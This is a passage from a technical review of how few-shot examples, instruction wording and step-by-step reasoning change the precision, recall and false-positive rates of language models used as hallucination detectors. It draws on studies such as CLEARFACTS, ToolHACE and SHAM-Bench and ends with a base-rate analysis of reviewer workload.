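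The shift went only one way, since the judge's acceptance rate was about the same with one "Yes" label in four as with two. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards "Yes", so "No" labels must first offset that bias. But with two labels of each kind, the judge's acceptance rate was within 2.5 points of the human rate, which leaves little bias to offset. Each unbalanced mix also had only one set of examples, so the asymmetry might not hold in a larger test.

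*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five small instruction-tuned models on entailment, using one-shot prompts with different labels. The label also significantly affected performance here for most of the models, and examples labeled as entailment, the equivalent of "supported", worked best. This may be because the models reject too many claims without examples, as those in Song and colleagues' tests did, and a "supported" example offsets this. If so, the same example would hurt a detector that already accepts too many claims.

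### One example in error detection

In medical error detection, one example lowered the false-positive rate slightly. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) tested whether models could find mistakes in clinical texts. One prompt used an example not matched to the case, and another used a similar case retrieved as the example. The last column applies each rate to the 900 supported statements in the worked example.

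| Prompt | False-positive rate | False alarms per 900 |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 27.7% | 250 |
| One example, not retrieved | 26.9% | 242 |
| One retrieved example | 25.2% | 227 |

The retrieved example lowered the rate by three times as much as the other one. The paper attributes this to the quality of the example. That is plausible, but we can't rule out from these rates alone that the model applied a higher threshold, which would also have reduced recall. A similar example may also help if similar texts tend to have the same label, because a model that merely copies the example's label will then be right more often.

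*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) reports a result that is harder to explain. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemma 3 marked errors in "highlights", short selling points that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. GPT-4o marked far too many errors. For the shorter descriptions, it marked 298, while two groups of human annotators marked 144 and 161. But when the researchers asked the models to be more lenient and showed them a correct highlight, the models marked more errors.

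Majority-label bias should have had the opposite effect, because the only example was a correct one, and so should the instruction to be lenient. The anti-recency bias that Tan and colleagues describe could produce this result. The models might also have used the correct highlight as a standard and marked anything less closely tied to its source. The new instruction might also have caused the result, for example by drawing attention to borderline phrases.

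The matter can't be settled from the paper, because Schmidtová and colleagues mention the result in a single sentence, give no counts, and didn't test either change alone. It is also unclear whether the models got worse, because some of the extra marks could be real errors they had missed before. The human labels would be an unreliable way to check. Only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, and experts found no error in 32 of the 60 marked passages they examined. The result does show that adding a correct example and asking for leniency doesn't reliably reduce false alarms.

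Other studies use one example but have no zero-shot run to compare it with, so they don't show how the example affected accuracy. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, 2025) tested four Llama models on 17,856 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with one example in every prompt. The best model judged 73.4% of the claims correctly when it had search results and chose between two labels.

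### Separating the label from the rest of the example

An example also shows the model what kind of text to expect and how to write its answer. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the labels in few-shot prompts with random ones and found that performance dropped only slightly. Showing the possible answers, typical texts and the overall format mattered more than pairing each text with its correct label. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) argued in response that correct labels make a much larger difference in some settings than the average result suggests.

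These findings are compatible with label bias. A single example's label could push the model towards that answer, while random labels on several examples tend to balance each other and so needn't push it towards either answer.

An example might also raise recall by showing the model the correct output format, an effect that the log-odds formula leaves out. If Qwen3-4B's span F1 of zero came from unreadable tags, one example with correct tags might sharply raise its measured recall without changing its threshold or how well it interprets the evidence.

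*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of labels in text classification. The experimenters keep the example texts fixed and change only their labels. They also vary the written category definitions separately to see what a model does when the definitions and examples disagree.

Swapping an example's label makes the example wrong. For hallucination detection, a cleaner alternative is to keep the statement and change the source so that the correct label changes. "Dover is in England" is unsupported if the source reads "The ferry to Dover leaves at 9 a.m." but supported if it reads "The ferry to Dover, England, leaves at 9 a.m." Both examples are correct, and their sources differ by one word.

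A researcher could test the detector on the same statements with no example, with the supported version and with the unsupported version. If the unsupported version mainly shifts the threshold, the detector will flag more supported and unsupported statements alike. If it teaches the criterion, the detector will mostly flag more true additions, such as the Nobel Prize statement, and the false-positive rate will stay about the same. The test would need many such pairs because Ahmad and colleagues' results varied so much from one example to the next.

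## Do several examples improve detection?

Several examples raise detection scores in some studies and lower them in others. The most consistent gains come from a study that changed the instruction along with the examples. When only the examples changed, the results were mixed or negative.

### Nine examples and a stricter instruction

Seo and colleagues report the most favorable result. They tested 12 language models on CLEARFACTS, their cleaned collection of statements from 14 benchmarks, with no examples in the prompt and with nine. Macro F1 was higher with the examples for 11 of the 12. The table shows seven of them. Its last two columns, calculated from the published figures, give the share of the ambiguous GRAYFACTS statements that each model accepted as supported.

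| Model | Macro F1, no examples | Macro F1, nine examples | Ambiguous statements accepted, no examples | Ambiguous statements accepted, nine examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 | 86% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 85% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 | 86% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.1 | 84.8 | 87% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 | 85% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 | 89% | 63% |
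| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.0 | about 84.4 | 56% | 39% |

One table in the paper gives Qwen2.5 32B a score of 81.2 with examples, the same as its score without them. This is probably a misprint, because the appendix gives 83.9 and the model's few-shot scores on the separate parts of CLEARFACTS also average about 83.9. The few-shot score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is likewise an average of its scores on those parts.

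Adding examples to the prompt can move a prompted model ahead of a small trained detector. MiniCheck-7B scores 81.2 on CLEARFACTS, which is higher than Llama 3.3 70B scores without examples but lower than it scores with them. Seo and colleagues note that earlier papers on trained detectors often compared them only with zero-shot models, and they recommend including few-shot models in the comparison.

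The researchers drew statements for the examples at random from ANLI, a collection of text pairs that people wrote to mislead earlier models, and from their own synthetic data, in which checking a statement requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Models such as GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for each example, and the researchers checked and refined it. Three examples end in "attributable", three in "not attributable" and three in "contradictory".

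Scoring merges the last two labels into one, so a detector should flag six of the nine examples, compared with 44% of the statements in CLEARFACTS itself. If models favor the most common label among their examples, as GPT-3 did, this prompt would make them more likely to flag statements.

The gain held with other sets of examples. Seo and colleagues made four more sets in the same way and tested them on four models, and all 16 runs scored higher than zero-shot. GPT-4o, for instance, scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with the new sets.

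But the two prompts also differ in their instructions. The zero-shot prompt states that a statement "does not need to be explicitly supported" as long as the document strongly implies it. The few-shot prompt instructs the model to use only the document and to reject a statement if any of its information is missing from it. It also requires the model to reason in separate tags for extracting information, drawing inferences and concluding.

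A new instruction can have a large effect by itself, as Valjakka and colleagues found when they tested a change of criterion. Seo and colleagues did not report a run with the strict instruction and no examples, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from the examples.

### Better judgment or more flagging?

A rise in macro F1 also doesn't show whether the models found more hallucinations or raised fewer false alarms. CLEARFACTS contains 693 unsupported and 897 supported statements. The hypothetical detectors below show two ways a score could rise from 85.4 to 88.7, as o1's did.

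| Hypothetical detector | Found, of 693 | False alarms, of 897 | Recall | Precision | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 551 | 84 | 80% | 87% | 85.4 |
| With examples, finds more | 600 | 84 | 87% | 88% | 88.7 |
| With examples, fewer false alarms | 551 | 30 | 80% | 95% | 88.7 |

Someone who wants to miss as few hallucinations as possible would benefit only from the first change. Seo and colleagues report separate scores for the two classes only for small trained detectors, so the split for the prompted models is unknown.

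All seven models in the table above accepted fewer ambiguous statements with the few-shot prompt, and the share o1 accepted fell by 25 percentage points. This suggests a lower threshold for flagging, which would raise recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are consistent with this explanation. It was already by far the strictest of the seven without examples, and with them it became stricter and lost accuracy.

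The hint is weaker than it looks because GRAYFACTS contains only statements on which at least one of four zero-shot models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had disagreed with the label. A different prompt would probably have brought some of these models' verdicts into agreement with the labels by chance. This explains less of the shift for o1 and Claude, which were not used to select the statements.

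Relabeling CLEARFACTS did not produce the gain from the examples. Every corrected label moved towards a zero-shot verdict, which should favor the zero-shot prompt. On the 11 benchmarks from an older collection called LLM-AggreFact, o1 gained 7.3 points on the original data and 5.5 after cleaning.

### Examples that resemble the test

The gains were uneven across the datasets in CLEARFACTS. Its LLM-AggreFact statements come mostly from summaries and answers to questions. It also includes Hover, where checking a claim means combining several facts, and CoverBench, where the source may be a financial table or structured data. The table gives macro F1 without examples and with nine.

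| Model | LLM-AggreFact | Hover | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 → 90.9 | 84.6 → 87.9 | 81.9 → 78.5 |
| o3-mini | 88.0 → 88.7 | 83.1 → 86.1 | 84.1 → 80.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.0 → 89.5 | 78.2 → 85.4 | 77.7 → 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.8 → 86.3 | 78.8 → 81.8 | 76.3 → 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7 → 76.1 | 67.8 → 70.7 | 60.1 → 63.7 |

All five models improved on Hover, which the synthetic examples resemble, but three of them got worse on CoverBench. The example documents included a table, but Seo and colleagues suspect that CoverBench's formats are too varied for a few examples to cover. On a fourth part, scientific claims from SciFact, most models already scored above 90 without examples and had little room to improve.

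Even within LLM-AggreFact, o1's score rose from 79.1 to 90.4 on one set of news summaries and fell from 83.8 to 79.4 on answers to experts' questions. Each of these sets has fewer than 90 statements, so a few verdicts could account for the fall, but the rise is harder to explain by chance.

### Small models and a "not"

Results from 2023 were already mixed. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) tested 17 language models on checking 150 news sentences against the corresponding articles. In 125 of the sentences, a program had swapped a date, name, number or pronoun, or added a negation. The few-shot prompts had one, two or three examples.

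In Laban and colleagues' table of balanced accuracy, 7 of 17 models scored higher with examples and 10 scored lower, for an average loss of 1.3 points. Of the six models that exceeded 75% without examples, only Claude 1.3 improved, from 76.4% to 83.9%. GPT-4 fell from 91.3% to 90.1%. The table doesn't match their text, where they write that examples helped 8 of 12 models, by 2.7 points on average, and hurt GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

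None of these changes is very reliable. Only 25 of the sentences were correct, so changing the verdict on one of them moves a prompt's balanced accuracy by two points. Many of the weaker models also scored close to chance.

In a later study, *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) varied the number of examples on harder material. They took items from three older hallucination datasets and had GPT-4o insert a "not" into each statement to flip the correct label. After automatic and manual checks, they kept 1,950 pairs of original and negated statements. Four small models judged both versions with zero, two or four examples in the prompt.

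The table shows accuracy on the 1,200 pairs from HaluEval, which make up the largest part of the data. HaluEval is a collection of answers, dialogue replies and summaries. Half of the items are hallucinated. Each cell lists accuracy on the original text first, then on the negated text.

| Model | No examples | Two examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.7% / 45.0% | 52.4% / 48.5% | 49.8% / 43.3% |
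| Llama-3-8B | 2.3% / 0.3% | 73.6% / 50.7% | 73.3% / 50.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.0% / 51.0% | 63.0% / 51.4% | 51.7% / 50.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.2% / 38.7% | 58.3% / 42.0% | 58.2% / 47.5% |

With examples, Llama-3-8B's score rose from 2.3% to 73.6%. This is the largest improvement in any of these studies, but it is almost no evidence of better judgment, since even a model that answered at random would get half of the items right. Seo, Moon and Lim report that, without examples, Llama-3-8B had trouble following the instructions for its answer, and their scoring required an exact match. The examples mainly showed it what an answer should look like. On the other two datasets, where it could evidently answer in the right form without examples, adding them changed its score on original text by about a percentage point at most.

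With two examples, the other three models gained an average of 6.6 points on the original HaluEval text, but they lost most of that gain with four. Across all three datasets, going from two examples to four lowered 9 of the 12 scores on original text. Adding more examples therefore does not always improve detection, at least for models this small.

Examples did not teach the models to handle negation either. Accuracy on negated text stayed near or below 50%, even though the prompts included negated examples. With two examples, Mistral-7B recognized 578 of the 600 hallucinated items in the negated HaluEval text but accepted only 39 of the 600 items without hallucinations. It seems to have treated "not" as a sign of hallucination.

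### Clinical summaries

Two studies of medical text used prompts with examples but don't show whether the examples helped. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to mark unsupported passages in 200 summaries of hospital stays, half written by doctors and half by language models. The study tuned the prompt on ten other summaries, trying step-by-step reasoning and different numbers of examples.

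The best prompt had a precision of 20.0% and a recall of 20.8% on the doctors' summaries, and 13.0% and 21.5% on the models' summaries. The main results compare prompts that differ in whether they ask for the type of error, not in how many examples they contain, so they don't show how much the examples helped. Even with examples, the detector missed almost four fifths of the marked passages. The task is hard for people too, since the two medical annotators agreed on only a little over half of the passages that either of them marked.

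Hegselmann and colleagues measured how examples affect hallucination when a model writes summaries. In 20 summaries, GPT-4 produced 14 hallucinations after seeing five summaries by doctors that could contain unsupported statements, 8 after seeing five cleaned ones, and 9 after seeing none. The numbers are small, but they suggest that flawed examples can increase hallucination and that good ones may be no better than none. Examples with wrong labels could similarly harm a detector.

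Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, used prompted detectors to help a model correct its own summaries. Llama-3.1-8B's first drafts contained 29 hallucinations. Its revisions contained 31 without a detector and 22 when a prompted detector marked the doubtful passages, so the detector was evidently useful. The paper includes detector prompts with and without examples but gives no precision or recall for either kind, so these results don't show whether examples improved detection.

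### Five examples that lowered the scores

ToolHACE, the dataset of answers based on the output of software tools, allows a cleaner comparison. Ivanov and colleagues used the same system prompt with and without examples. It defines each type of error and gives rules for marking it. The few-shot version adds five solved cases, one without errors and one for each of four types:

- The answer contradicts the tool's output.
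- The answer adds something that the output doesn't support.
- The answer offers an action that no available tool can perform.
- The answer leaves out something the user needed.

The table gives average F1 over the classes. The last type of error is scored separately, because an omission leaves no words to mark.

| Model | Responses, no examples | Responses, five examples | Spans, no examples | Spans, five examples |
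|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.95 | 63.83 | 65.79 | 66.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.50 | 55.25 | 65.51 | 63.55 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 65.90 | 63.56 | 67.84 | 67.15 |

With five examples in the prompt, all three models got worse at judging whole responses, and GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by more than nine points. Their span scores barely changed. The test set has 11,606 responses, so even the smaller drops are unlikely to be sampling noise, although five different examples might have given different results.

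Ivanov and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in the paper's text, where they write that examples sharply reduced span scores for every model and left response scores broadly similar. The text may describe an earlier version of the results. The table is more reliable because its averages agree with the separate scores for each type of error.

The paper attributes the supposed loss on spans to imitation. It says the models often repeated the tool call or its output instead of keeping to the required format, and that the longer prompt may have made this worse. This explanation fits the table better than the text. ToolHACE scores spans only where the model named the right type of error, so an unreadable answer that counts as a wrong verdict would lower the response score but be excluded from the span score.

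GPT-5.4-mini may also have started to flag too many answers. Its F1 on error-free answers fell from 76.2 to 63.5, while its F1 on omissions rose from 37.8 to 41.7. Four of the five examples contain an error, but 45% of the test answers are error-free. Majority-label bias could therefore have shifted its threshold in the same direction as in the CLEARFACTS prompt, but with a bad result this time. Precision and recall for each class would show whether the model flags too many answers, but the paper reports only F1.

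One of the examples may also have been misleading. It shows an answer that ends with an offer to prepare a report, which no available tool could do. When building the dataset, Ivanov and colleagues noticed that nearly all errors of this type ended in "Would you like...". They therefore reworded them and added similar offers to error-free answers, where a suitable tool does exist. A model that learned from the example to flag any closing offer would wrongly flag those answers. The instruction also describes such offers as a typical error, so the example could at most have strengthened an existing tendency.

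### Examples that a model labeled

Allen and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the examples in their competition entry. For each type of task, such as translation or writing definitions, they sampled 64 unlabeled items and had GPT-4 judge each one several times without examples. Their program then chose the items with the most consistent verdicts. If the prompt needed more than one example per label, the program also looked for items that differed from those already chosen.

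Allen and colleagues later removed parts of the prompt one at a time and measured the effect with GPT-3.5-turbo. Accuracy was higher without examples than with one per label. The examples slightly improved the rank correlation, which measures how well the detector's estimated probabilities rank the items in the same order as the human votes. Removing the definition of hallucination hurt performance much more than removing the examples.

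Some of GPT-4's labels may have been wrong, but the choice of items could be the larger problem. An item on which GPT-4 always gives the same verdict is probably easy, and easy examples do little to show how to judge close cases. With GPT-4 as the detector, the competition system was right on 92.9% of the items on which all human annotators agreed, but on only 62.1% of those on which they were almost evenly split.

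Adding more examples per label raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy, with little gain beyond two, but lowered the rank correlation. Allen and colleagues ran this experiment only on that older model, not on GPT-4, which they used for their best entry. That entry's fourth place in one track of the competition therefore doesn't show whether its examples helped.

### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the four studies from 2024 onwards that measured detection with and without examples.

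| Study | Examples in the prompt | Hallucinated examples | Required output | Effect of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEARFACTS | 9 | 6 of 9 | Reasoning, then one of three labels | Better for 11 of 12 models |
| Negated text | 2 or 4 | Half of the four | Yes or no | Mixed, and often worse with four than with two |
| ToolHACE | 5 | 4 of 5 | Error type and exact passages | Worse for all three models on whole responses |
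| Allen and colleagues | 2 | 1 of 2 | One of two labels | Lower accuracy, slightly better ranking |

The changed instruction is the difference most likely to matter. CLEARFACTS is the only one of these tests with a clear, general gain, and its few-shot prompt also had a stricter rule for what counts as support. ToolHACE kept the same detailed instruction when it added examples, and detection got worse. Allen and colleagues found that defining the task mattered more than giving examples of it. Examples may help mainly when the instruction leaves the standard vague. Seo and colleagues suspect something similar, attributing their gain to the difficulty of writing an instruction that covers every edge case.

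A model's bias before it sees any examples probably matters too. A set of mostly hallucinated examples should help a detector that accepts too much and hurt one that already flags too much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss on CLEARFACTS fits this pattern, and GPT-5.4-mini's loss on ToolHACE may too. A balanced set doesn't guarantee a gain, however, since Allen and colleagues used one and it still lowered accuracy.

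Model strength explains less of the variation in results. GPT-4o's score rose 4.0 points on CLEARFACTS but fell 1.1 on ToolHACE. On CLEARFACTS, the weakest model improved more than the strongest ones, but every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved.

Prompt length cannot be the full explanation either. The nine CLEARFACTS examples include documents and written reasoning, so that prompt is also long, yet it produced the best results. Length may still hurt small models, which would fit the losses between two and four examples in the negated-text study.

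The output format can make examples help or hurt. They helped Llama-3-8B, which had failed to give a simple answer in the required form. ToolHACE requires a much more detailed answer, including the type of error, the exact words and their character positions. Judging by their zero-shot scores, the models could mostly produce this without examples, so they had less to learn about the format from examples and more to copy.

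The examples also differ in where the reasoning appears. In those for CLEARFACTS, the reasoning about the evidence comes before the verdict. The ToolHACE format puts the verdict and the marked passages first and a short explanation last, so a model that follows it answers before it explains. Some of the apparent benefit of examples on CLEARFACTS may therefore come from better reasoning.

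## Does reasoning reduce the need for examples?

A model can also reason before giving its verdict without seeing any examples. The prompt can ask for step-by-step reasoning, and many newer models have a thinking mode that writes out their reasoning before they answer. If the CLEARFACTS examples were useful because of reasoning, these models might not need examples.

### Checking before the verdict

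A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A detector that reasons first can therefore also base its verdict on the findings it has written down, while one that answers immediately has to decide in the first token of its verdict.

Take the museum leaflet and the statement "The exhibition shows 40 letters by Marie Curie, who won two Nobel Prizes." The reasoning could go like this:

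1. The statement makes two claims, one about the letters and one about the prizes.
2. The leaflet supports the first claim, because it mentions "40 of her letters".
3. The leaflet doesn't mention any prizes, so the second claim is unsupported, even if it is true.
4. One unsupported claim is enough, so the verdict is "unsupported".

Without these steps, the many words that match the leaflet might outweigh the one claim that doesn't.

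Without a source, the model has to check each part of a sentence against its memory. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that says that the musician Paul Mounsey is Irish and that *NahooToo* is his second album. In its reasoning, the model first confirms the claim about the album, then recalls that Mounsey is Scottish, and concludes that the sentence contains misinformation.

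Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. It doesn't correct a wrong criterion either, since step 3 could also have ended with "Curie did win two Nobel Prizes, so this is fine". GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in its reasoning in the tests with swapped references. The Dover example, a true statement labeled "unsupported", is meant to prevent it. In principle, reasoning helps a detector find the evidence, and an example shows it what counts as evidence. Examples that include written reasoning may help somewhat with both.

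### Reasoning on top of four examples

Huang and Lane tested prompted detectors with and without reasoning on SHAM-Bench, their collection of human-annotated responses. The prompt they published has four worked examples, three with errors and one without, so their comparison measures what reasoning adds to a prompt that already has examples. The table gives average F1 over six tasks.

| Model | Spans, no reasoning | Spans, reasoning | Sentences, no reasoning | Sentences, reasoning |
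|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.298 | 0.442 | 0.504 | 0.631 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.425 | 0.498 | 0.641 | 0.691 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.383 | 0.425 | 0.559 | 0.620 |

The OLMo row compares an Instruct model with a Think model, so some of the difference may come from their training. Reasoning also helped Qwen3-4B on another benchmark, HaluBench, where the model judges whole answers. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) found that reasoning raised its macro F1 from 64.9 to 76.7 but took about 1.8 times as long to run.

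Without reasoning, the two small models in SHAM-Bench made opposite errors. Qwen3-4B marked too much, averaging a span F1 of 0.13 on responses without annotated hallucinations. These responses score 1 if the detector marks nothing and 0 otherwise, so Qwen3-4B must have marked something in about 87% of them. Reasoning raised its score to 0.67, which means it still marked something in about a third of them. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct rarely marked anything and scored 0.28 on responses that contain hallucinations, compared with 0.39 for the Think version.

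In Huang and Lane's results, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's span F1 from 0.176 to 0.720 on the RAGTruth summaries, where hallucinations are rare. It slightly lowered the score on four of the nine datasets, including the three with the largest share of hallucinated words. Most of Qwen3-4B's gain therefore came from marking less correct text as hallucinated. The four declines contradict the paper's statement that reasoning helped every model on every task.

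With reasoning, GPT-5-mini also improved mostly in precision. Averaged over the nine datasets, its span precision rose from 0.41 to 0.49, while its recall rose only from 0.60 to 0.61. The biggest change was on descriptions written from structured data, where precision rose from 0.27 to 0.51. Reasoning therefore reduces missed hallucinations less than the F1 scores suggest.

### Letting a program write the prompt

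Huang and Lane also used MiPROv2, a program that searches for the highest-scoring prompt by testing candidates on labeled data. They gave it 45 labeled responses, five from each dataset, and ran the optimized prompts only with reasoning on.

For GPT-5-mini, the average span F1 was 0.498 with the hand-written prompt and 0.497 with the optimized one. The optimized prompt mostly made the model flag more text, which raised recall on all nine datasets, from 0.61 to 0.67 on average, and lowered precision from 0.49 to 0.46.

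Scores on open questions, which come without a source document, fell for all three models. GPT-5-mini's span F1 dropped from 0.402 to 0.364. Huang and Lane suspect that the program adapted too closely to its few responses, which is plausible with five per dataset. The Think version of OLMo had a larger drop on descriptions from structured data, from 0.495 to 0.360. A detector that marked nothing would score about the same, since roughly 36% of those responses are clean.

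The paper doesn't print the optimized prompts, so it is unclear whether they contained worked examples. They may well have, since *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025), an earlier competition entry from the same group, describes MiPROv2 as proposing changes to both the instruction and the examples. The program could have kept, replaced or dropped the four original examples, so its results can't show what examples add to reasoning.

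The competition entry does allow a rough comparison between a better prompt and a reasoning model. The task was to mark false passages in answers in 14 languages. The score was intersection over union, which is the number of characters that both the detector and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. Averaged over the languages, GPT-4o scored 0.58 with the hand-written prompt and 0.61 with the optimized one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.61 with the hand-written prompt.

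This is weak evidence that reasoning could replace a better prompt, because R1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than reasoning. On the validation data, o3-mini, another reasoning model, averaged 0.50 over ten languages, lower than the 0.55 of the non-reasoning GPT-4o-mini. Only a comparison within one model can isolate the effect of reasoning.

### When the model has only its memory

Kadotani and colleagues found the largest effect of reasoning on recall. They had each model paraphrase sentences that state known facts, then change one key word in each paraphrase to make it false. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 26,803 true and 26,803 false sentences this way. The model then judged its own sentences without any source.

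Both prompts had ten worked examples. In the reasoning version, the examples also showed the steps of the check.

| Model | Recall, direct answer | Recall, reasoning | Precision, direct answer | Precision, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4% | 68.5% | 84.8% | 89.2% |

These models are old, and newer ones may miss far fewer errors of this kind. Still, the table shows that a detector given ten examples without reasoning can miss more than three quarters of the false sentences.

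GPT-3.5 Turbo's precision fell only slightly with reasoning, but its false-positive rate, calculated from the published figures, rose from about 4% to 11%. Given 1,000 statements, 100 of them false, the model would catch 22 of the false ones and wrongly flag 34 true ones when answering directly. When reasoning, it would catch 58 and wrongly flag 101. By the signal-detection formulas given earlier, reasoning made the model better at telling true statements from false ones (d′ rose from 1.0 to 1.4) and also more likely to flag statements as false (c fell from 1.3 to 0.5).

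Reasoning mainly reduced false alarms on SHAM-Bench, where Qwen3-4B had been flagging most clean responses, and mainly reduced misses here, where GPT-3.5 Turbo had been accepting nearly everything. In both cases, reasoning moved the model away from its initial tendency.

Kadotani and colleagues changed the examples and the reasoning together, so some of the gain may come from showing the model how to check a sentence. "Own hallucinations" is also a loose term for the test sentences, because the model was asked to make them false. When the researchers blanked out the false word and asked the model to fill the gap, it produced the same word only 3.17% of the time. That is above the chance rate of 0.775%, but the model would not readily make most of these errors by itself.

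Without a source, how much reasoning helps depends on what the model knows. With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. Kadotani and colleagues also sorted the sentences into 20 groups by how often people view the Wikipedia pages for the things mentioned. The rank correlation between page views and recall was 0.574, so recall tended to be higher for better-known subjects. Page views only approximate what a model has learned, and obscure facts may be harder to check for other reasons too.

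Qiu and colleagues found that, among the 14 models in HaluCheck, those that wrote more accurate descriptions of people and things in Chinese were also better at locating inserted errors in Chinese text, with a correlation of 0.83. General ability could explain part of this, since a stronger model is likely to be better at both. But a model that doesn't know where Mounsey was born is unlikely to notice that "Ireland" is wrong, however carefully it reasons.

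In the same benchmark, Qiu and colleagues switched thinking mode on and off in five Qwen3 models, using a prompt with three worked examples. Thinking helped the models locate and correct errors in altered Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions. One passage said that Samsung's television service runs on webOS. With thinking on, the model correctly attributed webOS to LG and Tizen to Samsung. In another case, thinking led a model to withdraw an error flag on a correct sentence about a film.

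Thinking raised recall and led to fewer "uncertain" answers on descriptions of things that don't exist. This is weaker evidence of better judgment, because all of these descriptions are false, and a model that had only become more willing to flag descriptions as false would show the same change. Web search results generally helped more than thinking did, which fits the idea that the models often failed because they lacked knowledge.

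### Reasoning with no examples at all

The three comparisons above all used prompts with examples. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning without examples. The detectors received a definition of a faithful answer, a question, a source text and an answer, and gave a verdict either directly or after reasoning. The data came from the six collections in HaluBench.

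Reasoning generally raised accuracy, so it can help without examples. But the accuracy of the smallest model, a Llama 3 model with one billion parameters, fell from 58.0% to 55.4%, perhaps because its reasoning was too poor to be useful.

When Chegini and colleagues raised the decision threshold until each detector wrongly flagged at most 1% of faithful answers, the detectors usually found fewer hallucinations with reasoning than without it. There were exceptions, such as on questions about COVID-19, where the reasoning model QwQ-32B found 70.6% of the hallucinated answers with reasoning and 26.6% without.

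The paper's explanation is that reasoning pushes a model's confidence towards 0 or 1, even when the model is wrong. In a related test on unsafe text, the probability of "unsafe" for one harmless message climbed from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. In hallucination detection, the scores of false alarms rose similarly on average. A higher threshold can't remove a false alarm that has nearly the same score as a real hallucination. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning helped, and raised QwQ-32B's recall on the COVID-19 questions to 79.2%.

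Extreme confidence might also make a detector less sensitive to the labels of its examples. If a "supported" example lowers the log-odds of an "unsupported" verdict by 1, a 60% probability of that verdict drops to 36%, which changes the outcome, but a 99% probability drops only to 97%. This protection disappears if the example influences the reasoning. Chegini and colleagues didn't test whether confidence reduces sensitivity to labels, since their prompts had no examples.

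### Substitutes or additions?

The evidence so far suggests that the benefits of reasoning and examples are at least partly additive. Reasoning improved detectors that already had three, four or ten examples in the prompt.

There is less evidence on whether reasoning makes examples unnecessary. The best evidence is that o1, which reasons before every answer, still scored higher on CLEARFACTS with the nine-example prompt, though that prompt's stricter instruction may explain the gain. For someone who can make only one change, turning on reasoning is better supported than adding examples, unless false alarms have to be extremely rare.

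To settle the question, a researcher would have to test one model with and without reasoning, and with and without examples, using the same instruction and statements in all four combinations. The scores below are invented.

| | No examples | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 70 | 76 |
| Reasoning on | 80 | ? |

In this case, examples add 6 points without reasoning. If the missing score is 86, they add just as much with reasoning. If it is 80, reasoning has made the examples unnecessary. A score between 80 and 86 would mean that the gains from examples and reasoning overlap, and one below 80 would mean that examples lower the score of a model that reasons.

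The examples should contain only verdicts at first, because examples with written reasoning would prompt the model to reason even in the "off" condition. A later run could add reasoning to the examples to see whether it helps. Like any test of examples, this would need several sets of examples and separate figures for recall and the false-positive rate.

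## Can language models serve as automatic fact-checkers?

Reasoning and examples can raise a detector's recall or lower its false-positive rate, but they can't change the base rate, the share of checked statements that are unsupported. The base rate largely determines how many of the detector's flags are correct, and so how much work the detector saves.

### The same detector at three base rates

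Call recall r, the false-positive rate f and the base rate π. The detector correctly flags a share r × π of all statements and wrongly flags a share f × (1 − π). Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

The table applies the formula to 1,000 statements checked by a detector with a recall of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. The last column assumes that a person needs four minutes to check each flagged statement, about as long as the reviewers needed per statement in Seo and colleagues' audit.

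| Unsupported, of 1,000 | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Checking time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 150 | 50 | 0.88 | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 90 | 0.44 | 9 minutes |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 98 | 0.13 | 32 minutes |

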